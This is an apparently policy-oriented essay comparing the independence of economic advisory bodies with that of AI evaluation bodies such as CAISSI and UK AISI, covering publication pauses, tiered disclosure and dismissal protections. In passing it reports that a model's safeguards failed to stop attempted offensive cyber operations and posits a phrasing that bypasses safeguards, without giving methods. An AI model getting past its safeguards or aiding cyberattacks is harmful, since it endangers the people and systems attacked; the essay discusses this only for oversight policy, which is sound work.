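Edwin Nourse, the first chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, thought the President's economists should not defend his policies in public, a question the Employment Act does not settle. He wanted the council to give scientific advice in private and stay out of political fights, so he refused to testify before Congress. He thought testifying would make him look like a salesman when he agreed with Truman and force him to choose between misleading Congress and embarrassing the President when he disagreed.

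Leon Keyserling, the vice chair, wanted to testify. He was a lawyer who had studied economics and helped draft New Deal legislation, and he saw nothing wrong with arguing for policies he believed in. The third member, John Clark, sided with him. Truman let each member decide for himself, so Congress heard from Keyserling and Clark but not from the council's chair.

Nourse had little influence on Truman, who rarely sought his advice, and resigned in 1949. Keyserling succeeded him and had more influence, but many in Congress came to see the CEA as an arm of Truman's Fair Deal, and it nearly lost its funding as a result. Arthur Burns, who followed under Eisenhower, testified behind closed doors as a compromise. Since Walter Heller in 1961, CEA chairs have generally testified in public and accepted that part of their job is to explain the President's program.

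Martin Feldstein did not keep to that program. As Reagan's CEA chair from 1982 to 1984, he warned repeatedly in public that large budget deficits were keeping interest rates and the dollar high, which hurt exporters and discouraged investment. He wanted lower spending but was also willing to raise taxes. The Treasury secretary, Donald Regan, denied that deficits had much effect on interest rates, and the White House spokesman mocked Feldstein in front of reporters.

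The council's annual report of February 1984 repeated the warnings. Although the President had sent it to Congress with his own Economic Report, Regan told senators that as far as he was concerned they could throw the council's part away. The legal duty to publish ensured that Congress received the analysis, but not that the administration would support it.

Feldstein kept his job until his leave from Harvard ended that summer, and the consequences were worse for the council than for him. Reagan left the chair empty until the following spring, while officials discussed abolishing the CEA altogether. The economic evidence partly supported both sides. The trade deficit grew to a record, as Feldstein's argument implied, but the economy grew by about 7% in 1984 despite the high interest rates.

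Feldstein could risk being unpopular because he had a professorship to return to. But a council that depends on the President's trust will lose some of that trust if it keeps contradicting him in public. The German council has little private access to the government in the first place, so it mostly avoids this problem.

### Whether central bank research favors central banks

Even when researchers are free to publish, their employer may influence their results. The best-known test of this concerns quantitative easing (QE), in which a central bank creates money to buy bonds and push down long-term interest rates. Central banks spent trillions on QE after 2008, so they had good reason to hope it had worked.

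*Fifty Shades of QE* (Brian Fabo, Marina Jančoková, Elisabeth Kempf and Ľuboš Pástor, 2021) compares 54 studies of the effects of quantitative easing on output or inflation in the United States, Britain and the euro area. Central bank economists reported larger effects on both than university economists did. The effect on output was statistically significant in all of the central bank papers but in only about half of the academic ones. Central bankers also used more positive language in their abstracts.

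The team also found that central bank economists who reported larger effects of QE on output tended to have better career outcomes afterwards. A survey of central banks showed that managers were often substantially involved in research, for example by reviewing papers before publication. Researchers at Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders were skeptical of QE, found smaller effects than other central bankers did.

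None of this establishes whose estimates are right. Central bankers know more about how their programs worked and may have built better models of them. People who think QE is effective may also be more likely to join a central bank. The economists who rose fastest may have done so because they were good economists, though ability alone would not obviously explain the Bundesbank result.

Martin Weale, a former member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, and Tomasz Wieladek (2022) replied in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* that some of the differences were no longer statistically significant when they gave less weight to extreme estimates. In an invented example, five central bank papers estimate that QE raised output by 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 4.0%, and five academic papers estimate 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3%. The averages are 1.7% and 1.08%, but most of that gap comes from the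 single 4.0% estimate, and the middle estimates are 1.2% and 1.1%.

In a further response, Fabo and colleagues argued that the extreme estimates were the last ones anyone should ignore. The five papers with the largest peak effects on output had all appeared in good journals, economists had cited them widely, and leading central banks had used them to explain QE to the public. Their prominence is a good reason to focus on them if the worry is that readers get an inflated picture of QE, but five papers are too few to show whether the typical central bank economist skews the results.

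*Optimal Inflation Rate* (Opatrny, Opatrny and colleagues, August 2026) points the other way. This meta-analysis gathered 777 estimates, from 116 studies, of the long-run inflation rate that would be best for the public. After allowing for differences between models, it found that central bank authors reported optimal rates 0.74 percentage points lower than university authors did. Opatrny and colleagues put the probability that author affiliation belongs in their statistical model at 89%. Many central banks aim for 2%, so economists defending their employer would be expected to report estimates close to that or to choose models that produce them. The estimates averaged 0.6%, with no suspicious cluster at 2%.

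This is good evidence against the crudest version of the charge, that central bank economists produce whatever number is official policy, but weaker evidence that their employer has no influence on them. Central banks tend to attract and reward people who dislike inflation and who might well favor a rate below 2%. Also, a paper on QE evaluates something the bank has already done with a great deal of money, so an unfavorable answer would be more embarrassing than a theoretical result about the ideal inflation target.

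AI evaluation bodies may have incentives to overstate or understate risk. A testing institute looks more important if it finds danger, while a center whose mandate includes promoting its country's AI industry has a reason to find that domestic models are safe. Nobody has yet compared enough government and independent tests to know whether either incentive affects the results.

### Researchers who change the subject

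Political pressure can also shape research before there is a paper for a manager to review. In early 2025, US agencies began screening research grants for words such as "diversity," "women" and "climate crisis." The word lists were not official bans, but newspapers published them and academics understood what they meant. In *Science under Threat*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) asked whether economists changed what they wrote in response.

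They collected 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists post these before journals review them, so the dates are close to when they did the work. The study divided American universities at the median by how much of their research funding came from the federal government. Universities above the median had more to lose, and the rest served as a comparison group. The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other:

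effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Rohner and colleagues estimated that the share of papers using flagged words in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at the exposed universities relative to those elsewhere. As a hypothetical example, a fall from 20% to 18% at the exposed universities and a rise from 20% to 20.5% elsewhere would give that estimate. The two groups had followed parallel trends before 2025, and a comparison with British universities gave similar results.

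About half of the decline came from papers whose main question was about one of these topics, so economists were not just swapping one word for another. The decline also appeared in papers that acknowledged no federal funding, which suggests that economists were censoring themselves and not only responding to canceled grants. But when the researchers classified each economist only by their own university, ignoring coauthors, the effect shrank to 1.2 points and was not statistically significant.

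The study covers university economists, not government staff, so it can't show how people at the Federal Reserve or CAISSI behave. But most professors at these universities had no boss in the administration, and many had tenure. A civil servant whose managers answer to a political appointee has more reason to be careful. Such caution is very hard to detect from outside because there is no rejected draft to find.

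### The New York Fed's tariff study

On February 12, 2026, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published a study of who had paid for President Trump's 2025 tariffs. Trump had written in the Wall Street Journal that foreign producers and middlemen bore most of the burden. The study found that American importers had paid 90% of it.

The method was to check whether foreign exporters had cut their prices. Suppose an American company imports a $100 part and the government adds a 10% tariff. If the exporter lowers the price to $99, the tariff is $9.90 and the importer pays $108.90. That is $8.90 more than before, so the importer bears about 90% of the tariff and the exporter absorbs the other dollar. Whether the importer then passes some of the cost on to shoppers is a separate question.

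On February 18 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, called the study an embarrassment and the worst paper he had seen in the history of the Federal Reserve system. He said the people associated with it "should presumably be disciplined," according to Axios' *Trump's economic adviser says authors of tariff study should be "disciplined"*. Hassett argued that consumers were better off because prices had fallen and wages had risen. But consumer prices had risen 2.4% over the year to January, and his argument was also not about whether exporters had cut their prices.

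Hassett's outburst was odd because he had once worked as an economist at the Federal Reserve Board and had chaired the CEA in Trump's first term. Michael Strain, an economist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, told Axios that the findings fit both standard economics and other studies. The Kiel Institute, a German research center, had put the American share at 96%, and a National Bureau of Economic Research paper at 94%.

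The CEA's acting chair, Pierre Yared, defended Hassett the next day. In Bloomberg's *White House Adviser Yared Defends Hassett Criticism of Fed Study* (2026), Yared said that criticizing a study by Federal Reserve researchers was not an attack on the central bank's independence, and that claiming otherwise was "a little bit hyperbolic." He was right that the White House may criticize researchers' work, even harshly. But Hassett had also called for the study's authors to be punished. Yared was hardly neutral, since the CEA's job includes advancing the President's agenda.

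By February 20, Hassett had regretted and retracted the call for discipline, according to a newsletter by the economist Laurence Kotlikoff. Nine Democratic senators still wrote to him on February 24 to ask whether he agreed that his comments were inappropriate, whether Federal Reserve staff should ever face discipline for their analysis, and whether the White House had pressured agencies that publish economic data (Office of Senator Alsobrooks, 2026).

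Hassett could not have disciplined anyone himself, because the New York Reserve Bank has its own directors, who appoint its president with the approval of the Federal Reserve Board. The authors had published under the usual disclaimer, so the bank did not have to defend their conclusions as its own. But the disclaimer did not protect the authors, and may have made them easier to single out. If the CEA's staff had reached the same result, the public would probably never have heard of it, since the White House would have had to approve its release.

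### The halt to CAISSI's reports

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISSI, then called CAISI, to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the executive order of June 2, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The article summarized a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The center was to continue testing models and sharing results inside the government. In May, the Commerce Department had removed from its website a section about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

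The Associated Press later overstated the case when it wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST lists several of the center's publications since June, including guidance on testing methods and assessments of three Chinese models. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of an American model from February.

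The list includes no report on a particular American model since June. Such reports were already rare, and the most recent one on the list appears to date from 2024, when the center and its British counterpart jointly tested a model before release. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 gives results for American models only as averages. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The assessment does not name those models, although the comparison clearly makes them look good.

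The center also seems to have dropped the question of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told it to study this and, as appropriate, publish the results. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited press reports that the center's latest evaluations left it out. In an August 13 letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, and what had justified blocking its reports. Publishing a Chinese chatbot's answers about Tiananmen Square seems unlikely to help an attacker.

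Republicans had complained too. On June 30, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible." In his letter, he argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests and help businesses avoid insecure Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He also noted that the executive order lets the NSA director decide when to share the government's classified assessments with developers and researchers.

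### The unpublished testing framework

The administration has also kept secret the voluntary testing framework that the June executive order called for. In early August, a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain how it assesses models and limits access to them (MLex, *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment*, 2026). The senators asked for a public account of the standards and, if necessary, a classified annex.

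The White House finalized the framework that month, but CBS News reported on September 10 that it was still unreleased. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) had reported on September 3 that a nonprofit, Protect Democracy, had sued federal agencies. The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, said revealed the framework only "very partly." The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

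It is normal to keep test questions secret, but secrecy about the rules of a test is much harder to justify. Like a school setting an exam, an AI evaluation body can disclose what a test covers, who marks it and what happens if a company fails, without revealing the questions. If it doesn't, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies equally. The Congressional Budget Office's estimates are often unpopular, but members of Congress know when the office has to produce one and who will see it.

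### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI publishes more, although no law gives it the right to do so. It names open-weight models when it publishes their results, as it did in July for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It has been more cautious with closed models. In a May 2024 report, it gave results for five models identified only by colors, so readers could not tell which company had made each one.

Some of its findings on closed models appear in the companies' own publications. With each new model, developers usually release a long document on its abilities and risks, called a "system card" or "model card". Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by the American center.

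This arrangement gets useful findings to the public at about the time of a release, and it shows that the companies took the institute seriously. But a company writes its own card and can choose what to include and how to describe it. The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic have at least negotiated control over their own reports, subject to redactions. UK AISI has less control over how its findings are presented, and is closer to a CEA economist whose best work appears in someone else's speech.

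### Reasons to keep test results secret

Security is a serious reason to withhold some results. A report that explains how testers got a model to write a working attack also explains it to criminals. Even a score alone can help them choose a tool, especially when the model is open-weight and nobody can withdraw it. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on July 23, four days before the deadline for releasing the weights. It stated that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Attackers would probably have discovered this quickly on their own, but some weaknesses are harder to find.

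Publishing a test can also ruin it. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include the test's tasks and answers if they are online. A company could train a model specifically for tasks it knows are coming. Economists don't have this problem, because no one can look up next year's inflation rate.

Publishing the NSA's classified tests could also expose secrets. If the agency bases a test on what it knows about a foreign government's hacking methods, the tasks could reveal that knowledge and perhaps how the agency got it. The threshold at which a model counts as dangerous could show an adversary what the United States is least able to defend against. Companies may also refuse to share unreleased models if they expect the flaws to be reported in the press. As long as access is voluntary, a body that publishes everything may soon have no unreleased models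 to test.

In June, these worries already applied to existing models. Anthropic had initially given its Mythos model only to selected organizations, so that they could look for software vulnerabilities before attackers could use the model to find them. According to Gizmodo, the instruction to CAISSI was prompted by concern that such models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Budd wanted more to be published, but accepted that the government had to protect American technology from theft and sabotage.

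The security argument for withholding information applies to methods, unfixed flaws and tests based on government intelligence, but it doesn't obviously apply to the existence of an agreement with a company, a general rating, or the program's rules. A blanket pause on publication withholds embarrassing conclusions as well as dangerous details, and people outside the government can't tell which it mainly withholds.

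Britain's OBR has shown that a careless release can do damage even when the contents are harmless. On November 26, 2025, its forecast became available online nearly an hour before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was due to present her budget. News agencies immediately reported the main tax measures it contained, and bond prices moved before she began speaking.

OBR staff had uploaded the document early so that it would be ready, and believed that the website would keep it hidden. Its web address followed the same pattern as earlier ones, so people guessed it without hacking the OBR. The OBR's investigation found 43 downloads from 32 internet addresses in about half an hour, and called the episode the worst failure in the OBR's 15-year history. It blamed weaknesses in how the OBR had published its forecasts for years, and found that someone had also opened the March forecast early.

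The OBR's chair resigned over the early release of figures that were accurate and would have been public that afternoon anyway. The OBR depends on the Treasury to share its plans in confidence, and a mistake like this gives a hostile minister a good excuse to share less. A similar mistake by an AI evaluation body could do much more harm, because a tax measure is secret only until the chancellor announces it, while a working method for getting around a model's safeguards stays useful to attackers until someone fixes the weakness.

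### Tiered disclosure

One way to reconcile these demands is to divide each evaluation into parts for different readers. Suppose testers examine a new closed model. It builds working attacks for 12 of 40 software flaws. They find a way of phrasing requests that gets past its safeguards nine times out of ten. A classified test also shows that it can help disrupt a particular type of industrial control system. The body could handle these findings as follows:

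| Reader | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The model's name and version, a rating such as "high" for cyberattack ability, the areas tested, the uncertainty, and a note that some details are missing | At release, or by a fixed date |
| The company | Full transcripts and the phrasing that defeated the safeguards | Immediately |
| Cleared officials | The classified test, its results and the systems at risk | Immediately |

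Bank supervisors keep some findings confidential and publish others. Examiners give each bank a confidential rating and list of problems. The Federal Reserve also runs stress tests and publishes the results for large banks by name. Before the first release, in May 2009, some people feared that naming weak banks would start a panic. The Fed announced that ten of the 19 largest banks needed a total of about $75 billion in additional capital. Investors were relieved that the figure was not higher, and most of the banks raised the money privately.

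That disclosure probably worked because a remedy was ready. The Treasury had promised capital to any bank that could not raise its own. Similarly, if an AI company can repair a safeguard, the testers can tell it first and publish the details after the repair. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days and then publish whether or not it has acted, because without a deadline a company could delay forever. Waiting for a repair doesn't work well for an open-weight model, because the developer can improve the next version but thousands of people may already have copies of the old one. The testers may therefore have to withhold the details for much longer.

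The hardest part is deciding who assigns each finding to a tier. A company would want nearly everything in the private report, and a security agency would want nearly everything classified. Under the American order, the NSA's director controls how classified assessments are shared and would have little to gain from sharing more. A better rule would make publication the default, require a written reason for withholding anything, and let someone outside the testing agency review those reasons. Reviewers with security clearance on the relevant congressional committees could do this, much as Gillibrand's group proposed to read a classified annex.

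Outside review matters because the public rating would rest partly on evidence the public can't see. A minister or company that can't change the evidence may try to change the label from "high" to "moderate" instead. Publishing the criteria for each rating in advance would make this harder. So would giving testers the right to state their disagreement in the report, as members of the German council can.

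There should also be a time limit on withholding material, as there is for the Federal Reserve's forecasts. The Federal Reserve's five years would be too long for most AI results, because by then hardly anyone would still use the model. One year might be enough for an ordinary cyber test, after which other researchers could check the testers' methods and whether their ratings had been reasonable. Instructions for making a virus more dangerous would still need protecting even after fifty years.

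## Protection from dismissal, budget cuts and political direction

An official who publishes an unwelcome finding can lose their job, and their office can lose its budget. Fixed terms, limits on dismissal, separate funding and a reporting line outside the government all reduce these risks. Of the American economic bodies, the Federal Reserve has the strongest protection and the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) has almost none, yet both have lasted for generations.

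### What the statutes provide

| Office | Term | Who can remove the head | Source of money | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEA chair | None fixed | The President, for any reason | Yearly appropriation | The President |
| Federal Reserve governor | 14 years | The President, for cause | Charges on the Reserve Banks | Congress, through reports and testimony |
| CBO director | 4 years | Either house of Congress, for any reason | Yearly appropriation | Congress |
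| Labor statistics commissioner | 4 years | The President, for any reason | Yearly appropriation | The labor secretary |
| CAISSI director | None fixed | The administration, for any reason | Commerce Department funds | NIST, and informally the White House |
| UK AISI directors | None fixed in law | The government, under employment law | Cabinet Office funds | Cabinet Office ministers |

The President appoints all three members of the CEA, and only the chair needs the Senate's consent (Justia, *Sec. 1023*, 2023). The statute sets no term and no grounds for dismissal, so members serve for as long as the President wants them.

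Section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act gives each of the seven governors a 14-year term and staggers the terms so that no more than one ends in any two-year period. If nobody left early, a President would fill two seats in four years and would need a second term to appoint a majority. Most governors do leave early, which gives Presidents more seats to fill. The President cannot reappoint a governor who has served a full term, so that governor has no reason to seek the President's favor in the hope of another. The four-year term as chair is separate from the term as governor, which is why Jerome Powell could hand over to Kevin Warsh and remain a governor.

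The Federal Reserve Board pays its staff and expenses by charging the twelve Reserve Banks, which earn most of their income from interest on bonds. Under the Federal Reserve Act, this money does not count as government funds or appropriated money. Members of Congress who dislike a rise in interest rates therefore can't retaliate by cutting the Board's budget, although they could change the Act.

The CBO's director has a fixed term but little protection from removal. Under govinfo's *§ 601. Establishment*, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate choose the director without regard to party. Either house can remove the director by resolution without giving a reason, though neither has ever done so. The current term ends on January 3, 2027, the day the newly elected Congress first meets, but a director may stay until a successor takes over.

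Separate funding protects an office's budget from the legislature but not from the office's own head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of Congress. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who wanted a much smaller bureau, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

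### Why governments tie their hands over inflation

The main economic argument for protecting central bankers is that governments are tempted to break their promises about inflation. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the general problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon applied it to monetary policy in 1983.

Suppose workers and firms agree on wages expecting inflation of πᵉ. If actual inflation, π, turns out higher, labor is cheaper than firms had planned for and they hire more people. Output then rises above its normal level by *a*(π − πᵉ), where *a* measures how strongly it responds to the surprise. The government would like output to be *k* above normal. It tries to minimize this loss:

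loss = π² + λ(*a*(π − πᵉ) − *k*)²

The first term is the loss from inflation, and the second is the loss from missing the output goal. λ is the weight the government gives to output relative to inflation.

Once people have settled their wages, the government treats πᵉ as given and chooses the inflation rate that makes the loss smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

π = λ*a*(*k* − *a*(π − πᵉ))

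But people can work this out too, so on average they expect the inflation they get. With π = πᵉ the surprise disappears, and the result is:

π = λ*ak*

The country has inflation, but output is no higher than normal. With *a* = 1, *k* = 2 and λ = 0.5, inflation is 1%.

Promising zero inflation doesn't help the government, because people don't believe the promise. If everyone believed it and the government kept it, the loss would be 2. But once people believed it, the government could reduce its loss to 1.33 by choosing inflation of 0.67%, which would raise output by 0.67%. People foresee this, so they expect inflation of 1%. Inflation is then 1%, and the loss is 3.

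Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that the government hand the decision to a central banker who cares less about output than the public does. If the banker's weight on output, λ, is 0.1 instead of the public's 0.5, inflation falls from 1% to 0.2%. Output does not change, and the public's loss, measured with its own λ, falls from 3 to 2.04.

Such a banker does less to soften a recession. Suppose an oil shortage would reduce output by 3% if inflation stayed as people expected. A banker with a λ of 0.5 lets inflation rise to 2% and limits the fall in output to 2%. A banker with a λ of 0.1 holds inflation to just under 0.5%, but output falls by 2.7%. Rogoff therefore wanted a banker who put more weight on inflation than the public did but did not ignore output.

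Delegation works only if the government can't take the decision back. If a President could replace the central banker as soon as people had settled their wages, people would expect it and plan for 1% inflation again. This is the theoretical case for long terms and removal only for cause.

Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, objected that the central bankers he knew did not try to push output above normal. If they don't, *k* is zero and the extra inflation disappears whatever the value of λ. His objection is a good one for central bankers but weaker for politicians, who may well want a boom before an election.

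### Whether AI testing has a similar temptation

A minister responsible for AI could face a similar choice. Suppose a company has a popular new model ready two months before an election. Releasing it now rather than waiting for better safeguards would bring 5 units of benefit and a 10% chance of 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units, so the country should wait. But a minister who expects to leave office before any harm appears might count only 40% of it. That minister would weigh 4 units of expected harm against 5 of benefit and want the release to go ahead.

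The person deciding again gives one of the costs the wrong weight, but Rogoff's remedy doesn't work here because an AI evaluator doesn't set policy the way a central banker sets interest rates. A very careful tester can't hold back a release that the minister favors, and under current American and British law the minister may not be able to stop one either. The tester only supplies the estimate of 10%. A minister or company that wants the release could press the testers to say 4% instead, which would make the release look justified to everyone.

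An AI evaluator needs roughly the same protection as a government statistician. The job also calls for a different kind of person than a central banker's does. A government can sensibly appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, because that dislike affects interest rates and not the published inflation figure. An evaluator who fears AI more than the evidence warrants would report the wrong probabilities, and ministers would learn to discount them.

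One argument against protecting AI evaluators as firmly as central bankers is that AI tests are much harder for outsiders to check than inflation forecasts. A protected evaluator could therefore do poor work for years before anyone had good grounds for dismissal.

### The evidence from central banks

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and average inflation of about 3%. The United States came next for independence and averaged 4.1%. Spain and New Zealand had the least independent central banks and averaged 8.5% and 7.6%. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment. This fits the theory that a stricter central banker lowers inflation without lowering average output.

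Sixteen countries is a small sample, and they differed in many other ways. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, which could explain both their independent central bank and their low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that the real cause was the financial industry's opposition to inflation. Where banks had enough political influence, governments protected the central bank and also kept inflation down. On that view, a country that copied Germany's central bank law without similar political support for low inflation would gain little.

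In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti assessed formal and actual independence separately in up to 72 countries. They scored central bank laws on 16 features, including the governor's term and the rules for dismissal, and counted how often each country changed its governor. Among industrial countries, those with more protective laws had lower inflation. In developing countries, the law had no clear relationship with inflation, but inflation was higher where governors changed more often. Argentina replaced its governor an average of 0.93 times a year, so the average governor lasted about 13 months.

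The turnover of central bank governors is a useful measure of independence because it reflects what governments do rather than what they have promised in law. But high inflation may also cause turnover. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* (Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan, 2008) covers 137 countries and finds that governments were more likely to replace a governor when inflation was high. Low turnover doesn't always indicate independence either, since a governor who always does what the minister wants may keep the job for decades.

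Later findings are mixed. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan's *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (2010) combined the results of dozens of studies. It found that journals had favored positive results, but that independence still seemed to reduce inflation after correcting for this bias. Their *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Revisited*, published the same year, used data on more than 100 countries from 1980 to 2005. When they allowed the relationship between independence and inflation to vary by country, it was significant in only a minority of them.

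Britain provides clearer evidence of cause and effect. In May 1997 a new government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Within days, bond prices implied that investors' expectations of long-run inflation had fallen by roughly half a percentage point. Nothing else about the British economy had changed that quickly. This shows that investors expected the reform to lower inflation, but it doesn't show how much the reform later did so.

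Officials who are protected from dismissal can still give in to political pressure. Arthur Burns, who had once rescued the CEA, chaired the Federal Reserve from 1970 and had every legal protection that governors have now. President Nixon's tapes record him pressing Burns for looser monetary policy before the 1972 election. In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel used records of contacts between Presidents and Federal Reserve officials to estimate the effects of such pressure, and found that it raised prices strongly and persistently without improving output.

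All of these studies concern institutions that make policy, so they don't show whether protecting advisers or testers makes their findings more accurate. The closest evidence is the tentative comparison of countries with and without fiscal councils.

### The dismissal of the labor statistics commissioner

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also reduced its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. That afternoon President Trump ordered the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, fired and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. McEntarfer was less than halfway through her term. The law gives the commissioner four years "unless sooner removed" and doesn't require a reason for removal.

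The figures didn't improve after the dismissal. The next report, in September, put August job growth at only 22,000 and revised June's small gain to a loss. Although the law had failed to prevent the dismissal, routine procedures protected the figures. Large teams of career staff compile the estimates by fixed methods, and commissioners normally see them only when they are nearly finished.

The protection has limits. The White House nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, to lead the bureau, and later withdrew the nomination. A commissioner who wanted to interfere could change the methods, delay a survey or drive out experienced staff, though this would take some time. AI evaluation bodies are more exposed, because their methods are new and change with every generation of models. A director who told testers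 to spend less time trying to get around a model's safeguards would change the result, but the instruction could look like an ordinary decision about resources.

### Stephen Miran's two jobs

Stephen Miran was chair of the CEA when Trump chose him for a vacant Federal Reserve Board seat with only a few months left in its term. Miran took unpaid leave from the CEA instead of resigning. The Senate confirmed him by 48 votes to 47 on September 15, 2025, and he joined an FOMC meeting the next morning. He was the only member to vote for a half-point cut in interest rates, while the others supported a quarter point. He stayed on the Board after the term ended in January 2026, as the Federal Reserve Act allows, and gave up the CEA post in February.

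Miran formally had the same protection from removal as any other governor, but he was on leave from a job from which the President could dismiss him. Martin Feldstein could annoy the White House because Reagan couldn't take away his post at Harvard, whereas Trump controlled the post that Miran would go back to. Miran had argued for lower rates before he joined the Board, so his vote may have reflected his own view, but because he held both jobs, nobody could tell whether it did.

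Section 10 of the Act requires governors to devote "their entire time" to the Board's business. The White House treated unpaid leave as meeting this requirement. A rule against holding another government job, even on unpaid leave, would have been clearer.

### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

In August 2025 Trump became the first President to try to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor, Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency had accused Cook of mortgage fraud, claiming that in 2021, before she joined the Board, she had declared two homes as her principal residence. Cook denies it. Trump demanded her resignation less than half an hour after the accusation appeared on social media, and announced her removal five days later. Cook sued, and a court allowed her to keep working while the case continued.

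On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* to leave Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office. The government had argued that only the President could decide what counted as cause. The majority replied that this would turn removal for cause into removal at will. It set a "substantial threshold," which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Without that threshold, any past misstep could become a pretext for dismissal, and governors would know that when they voted. The majority considered both actual independence and "the appearance of independence" important.

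However, the Court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook met that threshold. It ruled only that she should have been given an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Presidents can still fire governors if they establish cause more carefully, according to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026).

Trump is trying to do that. In October he set up a committee to investigate Cook and told her to attend a White House hearing in early November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). The committee's three members are Kevin Hassett, who had called for discipline over the New York Fed's tariff study, and two other Trump appointees, Andrea Lucas and Keith Sonderling. Cook declined to appear, and her lawyer called the process a façade for a decision already made,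 according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The committee replied to her earlier objections by reserving the right to hold her absence against her. The hearing is now set for December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

Legal protection has kept Cook in office for more than 15 months after the President announced her dismissal. McEntarfer, who had no such protection, lost her job in an afternoon. But Cook has had to defend herself throughout those months, and the other governors have seen what can happen to them. The director of a small testing office would probably not have the money or stamina for a similar fight.

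### How much protection Congress may give

On the day it ruled for Cook, the Supreme Court also decided by six votes to three that Trump could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect the leaders of many independent agencies from dismissal without cause. The President must now be able to remove at will officials who exercise executive power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, executive power includes suing in federal court, issuing binding regulations and deciding claims.

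The Court left open an exception for the Federal Reserve because the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, were also free of full presidential control. No AI evaluation body has a similar history. But the Court declined to define the limits of executive power, and acknowledged that not every office Congress creates has such power. It contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature."

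Congress may have more freedom to protect AI evaluators from dismissal if they only test models and publish the results than if they can also block a release. If so, evaluators who gain the power to enforce their findings could lose that protection. Reformers who want both would have to choose one or divide the work between two bodies.

A court might not apply the phrase to a center inside the Commerce Department, because it comes from an older case about work that helps Congress to legislate. A testing office that belonged to Congress, like the CBO, would be better protected because the President could not fire its head, although Congress could.

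### Cutting the money instead

Congress can close an office by withholding its money, without firing anyone or repealing its statute. It nearly did this to Truman's CEA, though the 1946 statute remained in force. Congress gave the council only about three-quarters of its usual money for the year ending in June 1953. At its normal rate of spending, the council would run out around March, soon after the next President took office. In early 1953 Congress funded a single economic adviser while Eisenhower decided what to do. He kept the council and appointed Burns to lead it.

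The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) fared worse than the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), although it had better formal protection. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats from both houses chose its director for a six-year term. Congress created the OTA in 1972 to explain technical subjects, which makes it the closest American precedent for an AI evaluation body. It had about 140 permanent staff and published around 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to missile defense.

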